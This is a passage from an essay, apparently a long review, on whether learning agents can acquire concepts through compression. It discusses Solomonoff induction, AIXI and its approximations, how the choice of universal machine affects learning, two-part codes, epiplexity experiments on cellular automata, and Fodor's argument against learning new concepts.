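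Laplace's rule of succession is easy to defeat. After n bits, of which s were 1s, it gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1. This probability starts at 1/2, and we pick 0. It then falls to 1/3, so we pick 1, the less likely bit. That brings it back to 1/2, and we pick 0 again. Continuing this way produces 010101…, a simple pattern that the rule never learns. A better predictor needs a more complicated sequence to defeat it, but one always exists, and the program that prints it needs only a few lines besides the predictor's own code.

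The argument does not apply to Solomonoff's method because the method isn't computable. We can approximate ξ(x) from below by running all programs for longer and longer and adding each program's weight once it has printed x. This estimate can only rise. But a prediction is the ratio ξ(x1) / ξ(x), and since the estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise, the estimated ratio can rise or fall. It eventually converges, but we can't tell at any given point how far it still has to move. Mathematicians call such a quantity limit-computable. The predictors that Solomonoff proposed, and that Leonid Levin later made rigorous, are computable only in this weak sense.

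In practice, someone has to stop the calculation and make a prediction. Sterkenburg argues that if a computable rule determines when to stop, the resulting approximation is a computable predictor, so Putnam's proof applies and it is not universal. If the rule isn't computable, we can't follow it. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, and that researchers would do better to examine the bias of their own algorithms.

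This argument is correct, so we can't use Solomonoff's theorem to show that a real robot will learn about balls. But the argument doesn't show that the robot needs the concept built in. The sequence that defeats a predictor is constructed from that predictor's own code, and there is no reason to expect a rolling ball to behave like that. Every real learner will miss some patterns, but one that starts without the concept "ball" may still be able to learn the patterns that balls produce.

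### A version that ran

AIXI can only be run in a reduced form. Hutter designed a version, AIXItl, that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps, but its computing time still grows as t · 2^l. Veness, Hutter and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the first approximation that could run on an ordinary workstation. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows clearly what a designer may have to build in when the agent no longer uses programs as its hypotheses.

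The agent replaces the set of all programs with prediction suffix trees. Each tree gives a probability for the next bit based on the most recent bits of the history, going back only until they match a context in the tree. For example, if the last bit was 0 and the one before it was 1, the next bit might be a 1 with a probability of 0.3. The agent learns these probabilities by counting. Simpler trees get more weight, as short programs do in Solomonoff's method. Although the number of trees is astronomical, context tree weighting computes the exact weighted average of their predictions in time proportional to the depth of the largest tree. To plan, the agent samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures instead of considering them all.

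This agent learned several small games without knowing their rules. In noughts and crosses, it learned from losing points that it couldn't play on a filled square. It needed 500,000 moves to get close to optimal play against an opponent that moved randomly, and 5 million in a poker game with three cards.

The largest test was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are worth attacking.

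Hutter says the agent adapted to these games "without any domain knowledge". This is fair about the rules, but it overlooks the sensors. Instead of the screen, the Pacman agent received 16 bits at each step: four for walls around it, four for ghosts in view, three for the smell of food, four for food in view and one for the power pill. It had to learn how to use these bits, but a person had already divided the maze into walls, ghosts and food and built those abstractions into the sensors.

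The trees also restricted what the agent could learn. A tree can ignore everything further back than a certain point, but to use the bit from ten places ago it has to distinguish all the combinations of the nine bits since. It therefore has no compact way to express "there was a ghost here a while ago, whatever has happened since", though a program can express that easily. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. They suggested, among other improvements, letting the trees branch on richer yes-or-no tests of the history, chosen from a list of predicates that the researchers would have had to supply.

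### What came after

In 2012 Hutter wrote that it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games by trial and error, and he thought a variant of this agent might do it. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published an algorithm that learned 49 Atari games from screen pixels, but it used a neural network instead of context trees.

Work on AIXI has continued. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) discusses a successor called Self-AIXI, which avoids the exhaustive search through futures. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies (rules for choosing actions) and gives more weight to those that best predict its own actions. This makes planning easier, but Self-AIXI still needs a mixture over possible worlds. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) still lists practical approximation as a key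 area of interest, with the agent of Veness and colleagues as its example. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, a group mostly from Google DeepMind that again includes Hutter, treat universal AI as an ideal at the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

Other researchers look for Solomonoff's preference for simplicity in ordinary neural networks. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who gave networks random parameters and recorded which functions they computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, and a function's frequency fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is a measure of its complexity based on a common compression algorithm. This is evidence that such networks are biased towards simplicity before they see any data.

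It is much weaker evidence that they approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg shows that one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation so that any computable predictor counts as an approximation, including the rule that can't continue 010101.

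## Does the choice of universal machine put the concepts back in?

A learner that weights programs by their length needs a machine to measure them on, and someone has to choose it. Solomonoff's guarantees hold for every universal machine, but each guarantee contains a constant that depends on the machine chosen. People who think abstractions must be built in suspect that the designer's concepts enter through that constant. If a machine has a short instruction for "ball", then whoever chose it did supply the concept.

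### The invariance theorem

The standard reply is a theorem from the 1960s. Let U and V be universal machines. Since U can imitate any other machine, some fixed string of bits makes U behave exactly like V from then on. Such a string is an interpreter, and c is the length of the shortest one. Now take the shortest program that prints a string x on V, put the interpreter in front of it, and feed the result to U. It prints x as well, so

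K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The argument also works in the other direction, with a constant for running U on V. A string's complexity on one machine therefore differs from its complexity on the other by at most the larger of the two constants, and this limit is the same for a single pixel as for a year of film.

### Green and grue in bits

Suppose one universal machine has a short instruction for "green". Another has one for Goodman's "grue" (green if someone looks before 2030, blue otherwise). Each machine has to build the other's colour word with a check of the date, which makes the program longer. With some invented lengths, the two compare like this:

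| | Green machine | Grue machine |
|---|---|---|
| "All emeralds are green" | 10 bits | 30 bits |
| "All emeralds are grue" | 30 bits | 10 bits |
| Prior odds, green to grue | about a million to 1 | 1 to about a million |

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a difference of c bits changes the prior odds by a factor of 2^c, or 1,048,576 for 20 bits.

Emeralds examined before 2030 can't change these odds, because both programs predict them equally well. After that, a single green emerald refutes the grue hypothesis if the camera never errs. If the camera reports the wrong colour 10 percent of the time, each report of green multiplies the odds in favour of green by 9, and each report of blue divides them by 9. If emeralds are green, each one then provides about 2.5 bits of evidence on average, so the learner with the grue machine needs about eight emeralds to reach even odds. With a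 camera that errs 40 percent of the time, it needs about 170. In general, the number of observations needed is roughly c divided by the average number of bits each one provides.

A malicious designer might build in a separate grue for every coming year, so that the learner is wrong again each January. But with a perfect camera, the learner crosses out programs holding at least half of the remaining weight after each wrong prediction. The program for green starts with a weight of 2^−30 and never loses any, so the learner can be wrong at most 30 times. On the green machine the limit is 10.

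None of this settles what the two learners should expect before 2030. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls machines of the second kind "gruesome" and objects that long-run agreement gives no reason to prefer green after a finite number of green emeralds. He is right, and the invariance theorem doesn't solve Goodman's riddle. But it does show that an ideal predictor can overcome a bad starting vocabulary if it eventually receives data that distinguish between the vocabularies.

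### How much can the constant hide?

Twenty bits is a small constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string s of a million coin tosses and a sensible machine, U_nice. He then defines a machine U_bad that prints s when given the one-bit program 0, and when a program starts with 1, runs the rest as U_nice would. U_bad is universal because it can do everything U_nice can with one extra bit. The probability of s is about 2^−1,000,000 on U_nice and more than 1/2 on U_bad.

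Sterkenburg points out that two machines' measures of complexity per bit of data converge as the data grow, provided we fix the machines first. If we instead pick the machines after fixing the data, the measures can differ by any amount.

Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a philosophical nuisance that arises only in specially designed examples, since nobody could build s into a machine without knowing it beforehand. That is fair for coin tosses, but the designer of a household robot knows beforehand that the robot will meet solid objects that keep their shape, and could choose a machine with instructions for them.

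For an ideal predictor that keeps receiving data, even a large stock of such built-in concepts is only a head start. Suppose defining "object", "position" and "collision" on a plain machine takes 100,000 bits, about the size of a short text file. By the invariance theorem, a learner with the plain machine needs at most 100,000 more bits to record any history than a learner with the concepts built in. If the concepts save 100 bits per video frame, the savings match the length of the definitions after 1,000 frames, or about half a minute of video.

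An ideal predictor has unlimited time, though. For a learner that has to search through programs, the same 100,000 bits could multiply the search time by 2^100,000. Missing concepts add little to the data the learner needs, but they can make the search infeasible. This is a strong practical reason to build concepts in, or to find a way for the learner to assemble them piece by piece.

Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on the machine as a flaw. Later he saw it as the proper place for whatever a learner already knows, and lost interest in finding an objective machine. This position is sensible, but it gives up the idea that the learner starts from nothing. A designer may assume as much as they like, and the theorem shows only that an ideal predictor could do without those assumptions.

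### Ten bits that an agent may never recover from

This protection does not extend to agents that choose their own actions. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a bad choice of universal machine can make AIXI perform poorly forever. Their dogmatic prior does this by making AIXI keep following an arbitrary policy.

For any routine a program can carry out, such as sitting still, we can define a world that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all possible worlds as long as the agent keeps to the routine, but gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else. We can then choose a universal machine that gives this "hell" a thousand times as much weight as the ordinary mixture.

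While the robot sits still, both alternatives predict the same observations, so the odds stay at a thousand to one. It could only find out which is true by moving. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, it calculates that moving would bring at most 1/1001 on average, so it stays still as long as it expects more than 1/1000 from doing so.

The machine behind this prior isn't very exotic. An ordinary program needs only 10 extra bits to run on it, since 2^10 is just over a thousand. For a predictor, 10 extra bits raise the limit on wrong predictions by ten. For AIXI, they can mean a lifetime on the same spot. Even when AIXI's whole task is to predict bits, a dogmatic prior can tie it to a routine that gets every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. (An agent that cares only about its next reward escapes this, because the threat of hell lies further ahead.)

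The same paper makes Hutter's optimality proof for AIXI less significant. Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one, but every policy has this property, including one that does nothing. For any policy and any rival, there is a possible environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival at the point where their actions differ. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, the version with limited computation, from taking any action.

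A dogmatic prior contains a superstition rather than a concept like "ball", and AIXI still learns to predict what happens while it follows its routine. But a robot that never pushes anything may get no data on what pushing does. The choice of machine can therefore permanently limit which concepts an agent can form.

Adding exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible world at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. Another method, Lattimore's BayesExp, makes the agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward shrink to zero in the long run, whatever the machine. Leike and Hutter object that the agent has to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward. An agent can also bring its average shortfall to zero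 by walking into a trap, where nothing it does makes any difference. An exploration rule is also a designer's choice, but it can be written without concepts such as "ball".

### Agreement in the long run, or a learner we can build

The defence of prediction relied on the long run. Any two Solomonoff mixtures give some weight to everything that the other considers possible, and a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962 then implies that their predictions almost surely converge. (The exceptions are real. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which they never come to agree.)

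But no program can compute these mixtures. Defenders reply that we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that they can't give this reply and also appeal to convergence. By Putnam's diagonal argument, every computable predictor assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may assign zero to different sequences, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies.

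In his example, one predictor treats the data as tosses of a fair coin, and another is certain that every digit is 0. If both watch an endless row of 0s, the first still gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2 after a million digits, and the second still gives it 1. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that if a learner considers something possible that another rules out, it must also give some probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same evidence.

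We could require all acceptable approximations to have the same blind spots, but this would exclude some computable patterns in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid. A defender might also say that the approximations are only tools for calculating the learner's real, uncomputable probabilities, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can have such probabilities.

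The dilemma is sound, but it removes a guarantee and doesn't show that actual learners will disagree. If two robots weigh hypotheses as Solomonoff's learner does and both give some weight to the program that moves the ball, both will end up predicting the ball well, however different their machines are. If one can't express that program, more data won't supply it. So for a robot we can build, the important thing is which hypotheses it can express. Sterkenburg adds that arguments for a preferred machine look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias.

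### Is there a natural machine?

The choice of universal machine wouldn't be a problem if one machine were the natural one. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. U_bad fails this test because its interpreter must contain a million random bits. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that the test is circular, because we would first have to agree on the reference machine, and the obvious candidate would be the most natural one. They still expect the choice to matter little as long as the machine is intuitively natural.

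The test is also too lenient for agents. Leike and Hutter list the interpreter lengths for their bad machines. For a simple routine such as sitting still, the dogmatic machine and the ordinary one each have a short interpreter on the other, so a ban on long interpreters would still allow the dogmatic machine.

In 2010 Müller tried to avoid picking a machine. He reasoned that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. U_nice needs about a million input bits to turn into U_bad, while U_bad needs only one to turn into U_nice. He therefore imagined a random walk in which random input bits turn one universal machine into another. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine could serve as that machine's weight, and U_bad would get very little weight.

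The walk doesn't settle. Müller constructed an endless chain of machines, each a slightly altered copy of the one before. The first turns into the second with probability 1/2, the second into the third with probability 3/4, the third into the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. These probabilities multiply to about 0.29, so a walk that starts on this chain has at least about a 29 percent chance of never coming back. This rules out a stable set of weights. Stable weights do exist for some restricted collections of machines, but somebody has to choose the collection.

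He also gives a reason to expect other attempts to fail. Suppose we rename the output strings of every machine in some computable way, such as swapping the strings for "green" and "grue". The renamed machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so no method based only on imitation can distinguish the two collections. This is Goodman's symmetry again, and it suggests that a preference for one machine has to come from outside the mathematics, perhaps from what is easy to build out of transistors or neurons.

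### Weak rules instead of short ones

Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, takes the more radical view that a preference for short descriptions is the wrong preference, whichever universal machine is used.

His formalism starts with the set of all states the world could be in. A fact is the set of states in which it is true. A vocabulary is a selection of facts, and it defines an abstraction layer, which he compares to a window onto part of the world. A laptop or an organism can serve as an abstraction layer. A statement is any set of facts from the vocabulary that can be true together, and its length is the number of facts in it. The completions of a statement are all the statements that contain it, including the statement itself. These completions form the statement's extension, and a statement with more completions is weaker.

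Suppose a robot's vocabulary consists of "there is a ball", "the ball is on the floor", "the ball is red", "the light is on" and "the room is empty and dark". The first four are compatible with each other, but the last excludes each of them. The statement "there is a ball and the light is on" contains two facts and has four completions, because we can add that the ball is on the floor, that it is red, both or neither. "The room is empty and dark" contains one fact and has only itself as a completion. The statement about the ball is weaker because it has more completions, even though it is longer.

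In this formalism, a policy is a statement that restricts which outputs a system may give. When several policies fit the examples so far, Bennett recommends the weakest one, on the principle that explanations should be no more specific than necessary.

To show that length is the wrong guide, he considers what happens without an abstraction layer, when the vocabulary contains every possible fact. For any statement, however long, some single fact is then true in exactly the same states, so one fact can express any behaviour and all behaviours are equally complex. Differences in complexity arise only when a vocabulary leaves some facts out. This resembles Watanabe's theorem, in which all objects are equally similar until somebody weights some predicates more than others.

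The proof as printed has a gap, because it gives the long statement and the single fact the same extension. By his definition, every statement belongs to its own extension and contains every statement it completes, so two different statements can't have the same extension. The two are still true in the same states, which is enough to show that length depends on the vocabulary, but not that they are equally weak. Also, no universal machine can treat all behaviours alike, because there are only 2^n programs of n bits.

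The case for choosing the weakest hypothesis assumes that all tasks are equally likely. In a 2023 paper, *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett made this case by counting the tasks a policy could fit. If a policy allows n outputs beyond those the examples cover, it allows 2^n sets of further correct outputs, so each additional output doubles the number of tasks it could fit. He justifies treating tasks as equally likely by saying that the world is impartial between goals.

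Whether weak policies have an advantage depends on how we count the tasks a policy gets right. In the 2024 definitions, a task is a set of inputs and a set of correct outputs, and a policy is correct only if it allows exactly those outputs for those inputs. Each policy is therefore correct for at most one set of outputs per set of inputs. If all tasks are equally likely, weak policies have no advantage, much as in the no-free-lunch theorems. They have one only if we count a policy as correct for every set of outputs it allows.

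The vocabulary determines which tasks exist, so it also affects what counts as "equally likely". Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this kind of problem with 1,000 draws from an urn of black and white balls. If every number of black balls from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, the probability that all 1,000 are black is 1 in 1,001. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, the probability is 1 in 2^1000. Both assumptions are impartial, so we can't use impartiality to choose between them.

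Bennett also ran experiments with binary addition and multiplication. The program was given a sample of correct answers, picked either the weakest or the shortest rule that fitted them, and passed if the rule also held for the rest of the task. The 2024 paper reports a 110 to 500 percent improvement, but *How to Build Conscious Machines* (Bennett, 2025) says that weak rules generalised at 110 to 500 percent of the rate of short ones, or 1.1 to 5 times as often, which fits the factors in the 2023 paper. At the low end, then, weak rules generalised only a tenth more often than short ones, whereas a 110 percent improvement would mean more than twice as often.

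These results are encouraging for weakness on small problems, but they don't support the assumption behind the theorem, because arithmetic is hardly a random draw from all possible tasks. The short rules that lost were also short in one small vocabulary, so the results are far from a test of weakness against Solomonoff induction.

Bennett still has to explain why short rules work so well in practice. A bounded region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, so he treats every real system as having a finite vocabulary. Engineers try to make their programming languages versatile, and natural selection favours organisms that adapt. In both cases, he argues, widely applicable constraints end up with short expressions, and short rules generalise because they tend to be weak. He offers no data, but the explanation is plausible for languages shaped by people or evolution. If it is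 right, a learner that prefers short descriptions succeeds partly because of how people or evolution shaped its language.

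## Does the shortest description of a history contain concepts?

Hutter's case for emergence rests on the conjecture that the shortest programs reproducing an agent's history already contain its concepts. We can check this for some histories that are simple enough to compress by hand.

### One moving light

Suppose a film has 1,000 frames, each an 8 by 8 grid with one lit cell. The light moves one step diagonally per frame and bounces off the edges.

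| Code | What it stores | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 64 bits for every frame | 64,000 bits |
| Coordinates | a column and a row for every frame, 3 bits each | 6,000 bits |
| Motion law | the law, the starting state and the number of frames | a few hundred bits |

The law for columns adds u, which is +1 or −1, to the column number and flips the sign of u whenever the next step would leave the grid. Rows work the same way. The starting state takes 8 bits (3 for the column, 3 for the row and 1 for each direction), the number of frames takes 10, and the rest is the text of the law.

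"Position" first appears in the second code, as the six bits that select the lit cell. Any numbering of the 64 cells would work there, even a scrambled one, but the motion law works only if adding 1 to a cell's number gives the number of the neighbouring cell. If someone had scrambled the camera's wires, a program could store the correct order of the pixels in 296 bits and then use the same law. So even the layout of space could emerge from compression here.

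"Velocity" appears only in the third code, as the sign u, because the program must distinguish a light moving left in column 3 from one moving right.

However, the light repeats its path every 14 frames, so a program could also list 14 positions in 84 bits and loop through them. That program is at least as short as the law, and it contains no velocity, only a place in a list. The law gives the shorter description when the history is more varied. Each additional film with a new starting point adds 8 bits to the law's description and up to 84 to the list's. A larger grid also lengthens the list, since on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 the path takes 1,998 frames to repeat. Compression therefore does produce the concept of velocity, but only if the learner has seen enough for the concept to shorten the description.

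### Separating structure from noise

Now suppose a fault in the camera flips one random pixel in every frame. It takes 6 bits to say which of the 64 it was, so the film needs another 6,000 bits that no law can shorten. A two-part code keeps these apart from the law. Its first part describes a model H and its second part describes the data given the model, for a total of

L(H) − log₂ P(data | H).

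In 1973 Kolmogorov proposed a version in which the model is a finite set of possible data. The second part then only has to pick out the actual data from the set, which takes log₂ of the set's size. With rough figures for the first part, the faulty film gives:

| Set of films | Bits to describe the set | Bits to pick out the film | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All films | a few | 64,000 | 64,000 |
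| A light anywhere, one flipped pixel per frame | 100 | 11,000 | 11,100 |
| The bouncing light, one flipped pixel per frame | 300 | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| This film only | 6,300 | 0 | 6,300 |

A set is an algorithmic sufficient statistic if its total is about as short as the shortest program for the data. The last two sets qualify. As *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out, the set that contains only the data always reaches the minimum, so the aim is to find a set with a simple first part and a total almost as short. The simplest such set is the minimal sufficient statistic. In this table it is the bouncing light, and the random flips are left over as noise. This seems to define the concepts in a history.

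The definition is hard to use. Vitányi and Li note that there are generally many ways to divide data into meaningful and random information. In a painting, the meaningful part may be the image, the brush strokes or something finer, depending on our interests. Kolmogorov's condition is meant to force one division, but no general method can compute that division. According to *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, a search can keep finding shorter two-part codes, and thereby better models, but it can't similarly approximate how well those models fit the data.

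*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) raises a worse problem. It shows that the trade-off in our table is flat for data that carry little information about the halting sequence, an uncomputable list of which programs eventually stop. For such data, a very simple set already gives a total close to the minimum. Under a postulate Epstein adopts, this includes everything found in nature.

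To see how this can happen, take the set of everything that programs of up to 6,300 bits print within a billion steps. We have just described it in one sentence. It contains our film, and about 6,300 bits are enough to pick the film out. The total is therefore as good as the best in the table, but the light, the law and the flips are now all in the second part, which was supposed to hold the noise. (With a law as short as ours the saving is small, but the description of the set hardly grows when the law gets longer.)

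Epstein concludes that two-part codes need restrictions. Restricting the models to sets that look sensible comes close to building in the concepts. A limit on computation favors particular concepts less, and it would exclude the set in the last paragraph, because a learner would have to run about 2^6,300 programs to list it.

### A world without gliders in its law

Position and velocity were part of the law governing the light's motion, but many concepts aren't part of any such law. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life runs on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell's next state depends on its current state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off. Nine possible counts and two states make 18 cases, so 18 bits, one for each case, are enough to specify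 the whole physics of this world.

A glider is a pattern of five cells that recovers its shape every four ticks, one cell further along the diagonal:

```
tick 0    tick 1    tick 2    tick 3    tick 4
.O..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..O.      O.O.      ..O.      .O..      ..O.
OOO.      .OO.      O.O.      ..OO      ...O
....      .O..      .OO.      .OO.      .OOO
```

The shortest program for a long Life history generally consists of the cell rule, the starting grid and an instruction to repeat, with no description of a glider. If somebody had placed a hundred gliders in the starting grid, the program could be made shorter by defining the shape once. But gliders also form by themselves from random starts, and then nothing in the program corresponds to them.

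A predictor with unlimited computation doesn't need the concept of a glider, because it can apply the rule to every cell and always be right. Solomonoff's mixture would also include programs that track gliders, but they could not improve on these predictions.

The difference is enormous when a predictor has limited time. Suppose a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells is empty except for one glider near the corner. Finding the glider's position after 1,000 ticks by applying the rule to every cell takes a billion updates. Someone who knows that a glider moves one cell diagonally every 4 ticks can divide 1,000 by 4 and add 250 to the row and the column.

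### When is a pattern real?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used Life to argue that beliefs are real in the same way as gliders. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, which lists every dot. It doesn't matter whether anyone has found that description.

His simplest example is a frame of 900 dots with alternating black and white bars, each ten dots wide, overlaid with noise. One can send the frame as "bars, with the following exceptions", which works well if only a few dots are wrong. If a quarter of them are wrong, the 225 exceptions take about 10 bits each, or 2,250 in total, while the bit map takes only 900. The pattern still passes the test, because a code that gives each dot a probability of 3/4 of having the expected colour takes about 730 bits, which leaves 170 to describe the bars.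 When half the dots are wrong, the code saves no bits and there is no pattern left.

Gliders pass this test too. It requires only a description shorter than the bit map, so it doesn't matter that the cell rule may be shorter still. The test is a reasonable way to check whether a concept corresponds to some pattern in the history, but a poor guide to which concepts a learner will form. Any saving counts, and a rich history must contain a vast number of patterns that save a bit or two.

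To explain which patterns people use, Dennett considered how much calculation each requires. Cells in the Game of Life never move, but at the level of gliders there are lasting objects that move, collide and "eat" one another. Predictions at this level take little calculation, though they can fail because stray debris can break a glider. In principle, one can even build a computer out of gliders and have it play chess. Its next move can then be predicted by looking for a good move under the rules of chess, instead of tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks.

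He also thought that two observers could use different, equally real patterns in the same data. One bets on a simple pattern and accepts many errors, the other bets on a complicated pattern with fewer errors, and both get rich. They disagree about which parts of the data are noise. If so, the data alone don't determine the concepts, which also depend on the observer's resources.

### Structure for an observer with a budget

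Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a description takes to run. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), a survey of the links between learning and compression, calls it philosophically relevant but not by itself an adequate foundation for computational learning, which needs a theory of descriptions with a time limit.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put the budget into the two-part code. Let X be random data and T a limit on running time. Consider only programs P that can compute the probability of any possible data, and generate samples, within that limit. Let P* be the one that minimises

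|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over X. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity", and measures their structure. The second term, for the same program, is their time-bounded entropy, and measures what still looks random to this observer.

The definition rules out the trick that emptied Kolmogorov's first part, because no program could compute those probabilities within the time limit. It also makes structure depend on the observer. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program, so an observer with unlimited computing time would find its output simple. But Finzi and colleagues prove that the output has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time.

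Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers trained neural networks and estimated the programs' lengths from the training process. A rough estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. A large area means the network kept learning regularities for a long time.

Their test worlds were one-dimensional relatives of Life, in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The networks received a row of 64 cells and had to predict its state 48 steps later.

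| Rule | What it produces | Entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic patterns | low | low |
| 30 | apparent randomness | high | low |
| 54 | gliders and collisions | medium | high |

All three rules fit into 8 bits. The difference lies in what a bounded observer can make of their consequences.

A second experiment varied the computing budget for rule 54, now over 64 steps. Some networks had to predict the final row directly. Others, called looped networks, first produced 15 intermediate rows, four steps apart, which makes it feasible to simulate the rule. With small budgets the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget the looped networks did better, and both the total code length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues explain that the direct networks had to learn more and more kinds of gliders and collisions,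 while the looped ones probably found the short rule and ran it.

This fits the glider example, in which more computation first adds structure to the best model and then makes that structure unnecessary. But the evidence is indirect, because epiplexity measures how much a network has learned, not what it has learned. We can only infer from the amount that the networks learned about gliders. The researchers also gave the looped networks the intermediate rows as training targets, which must have made the rule easier to find.

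They define emergence along the same lines, by comparing two observers, one with much less time than the other. The data are emergent if both observers need programs of about the same length to predict one step, but the observer with less time needs a longer program to predict many steps, and the difference in length grows without limit as the world gets larger. They haven't proved that Life satisfies this definition, though it seems likely.

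Chess offers some evidence that the extra structure is reusable, as a concept should be. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on games recorded either as the moves followed by the final board, or as the final board followed by the moves. The second order is harder because the network has to infer how the game could have led to that board. It also produced higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks from the harder order were clearly better than the others at judging who was ahead in a position, but about equally good at chess puzzles. With small budgets, the two orders gave the same epiplexity, presumably because the networks learned only surface statistics.

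A learner can therefore have too little computation to form abstractions, as well as too much. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies this to language models that generate their own training data, which should be neither too simple nor too hard for the current model.

### Finding one feature at a time

A bounded learner that would benefit from a concept still has to find it. In 2015, Franz suggested starting with a small space of hypotheses and extending it in directions that the data indicate. *A theory of incremental compression* (Franz, Antonenko and Soletskyi, 2019) develops a mathematical theory of compressing data in stages.

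At each stage the learner looks for two short programs. One, f′, turns the data x into a shorter remainder r. The other, f, turns r back into x. The program f counts as a feature if

f(r) = x and length(f) + length(r) < length(x).

For example, if x starts with a million 1s, f′ can replace them with their count, and f can write them out again. The learner then treats r as the new data and repeats the process until it can't compress any further.

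Our film of the moving light fits this scheme. The first feature turns pixel numbers into frames and leaves a remainder of 6,000 bits. The second uses the motion law to turn a starting state into a list of positions. Each saves bits without the other, which makes the search much easier. Suppose a full description needs a 200-bit program, so that trying all programs of that length takes about 10^60 attempts. If the description instead splits into ten features of 20 bits, each with an f′ of 20 bits, trying all pairs at every stage takes about 10^13 attempts.

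Franz and colleagues prove that if the learner always takes the shortest feature, the features are incompressible and share essentially no information with one another or with the final remainder, and the total length comes close to the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. We want concepts to be independent in this way, since knowing an object's colour shouldn't already tell us its shape.

These guarantees require the data to break up into features that each save bits immediately. A concept that saves bits only in combination with three others would fail the test at its own stage. Taking a longer feature than necessary adds bits to the final description, and a learner can't in general know that it has found the shortest one. The paper therefore also presents ALICE, a computable version of the method.

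Two degenerate features limit what we can conclude about concepts from the theory. Any compressible string has a feature that contains its entire shortest description and leaves no remainder. A universal machine is also a feature of any string that is compressible enough, and it leaves the shortest program as the remainder. This second case resembles the trick with Kolmogorov's sets, because the feature is the same for all data and everything specific is in the remainder. Whether a learner finds "position" or this empty feature first depends on which is shorter on its reference machine. Franz and colleagues expect a natural choice of machine to allow more specific features, which is plausible, but they cannot prove it.

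### Why a limit on computation can help

Limited computation is an obstacle to learning concepts, as the previous sections discussed, because the search for a missing concept can take impossibly long. But in Life, limited computation is also the only reason to have the concept of a glider.

Balls are more like gliders than like the speed of light in our universe, because they don't appear in any law of fundamental physics. Given unlimited computation, the shortest description of a robot's history might consist of physical laws, a starting state and some way of locating the robot's camera. Finzi and colleagues allow that much simpler programs of this sort could model natural data, but think no physically possible observer could do the computation. If they are right, Hutter's conjecture is least secure for AIXI, the ideal agent he had in mind, which could predict every bounce of a ball without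 anything in its best program that corresponds to the ball.

A real robot has to predict the ball's path before the ball arrives, and it can't do that atom by atom. It needs a description that is quick to use, even if that description is longer or less accurate. Abel includes the same requirement in his theory of abstraction for learning agents, where a good abstraction has to reduce the time an agent spends planning or learning.

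A time limit alone doesn't lead a learner to the concept of a glider, because even a very small learner needs only the cell rule to predict a single tick. The concept becomes worth learning when the learner has to predict many ticks ahead. A designer usually decides how far ahead it must predict, but can set both that distance and the time limit without knowing about gliders.

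## Can a learner gain a concept that its starting language lacks?

A learner that has to predict the Game of Life many ticks ahead would benefit from the concept of a glider, but that doesn't explain how it could come to have it. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning can never supply a basic concept, because the learner would need the concept in order to learn it. His argument has five steps:

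1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about which things it applies to, and to test that hypothesis against experience.
2. A learner can only form hypotheses that its inner language can express.
3. A correct hypothesis about what a concept applies to already expresses that concept.
4. So a learner can only learn concepts that its language could express beforehand.
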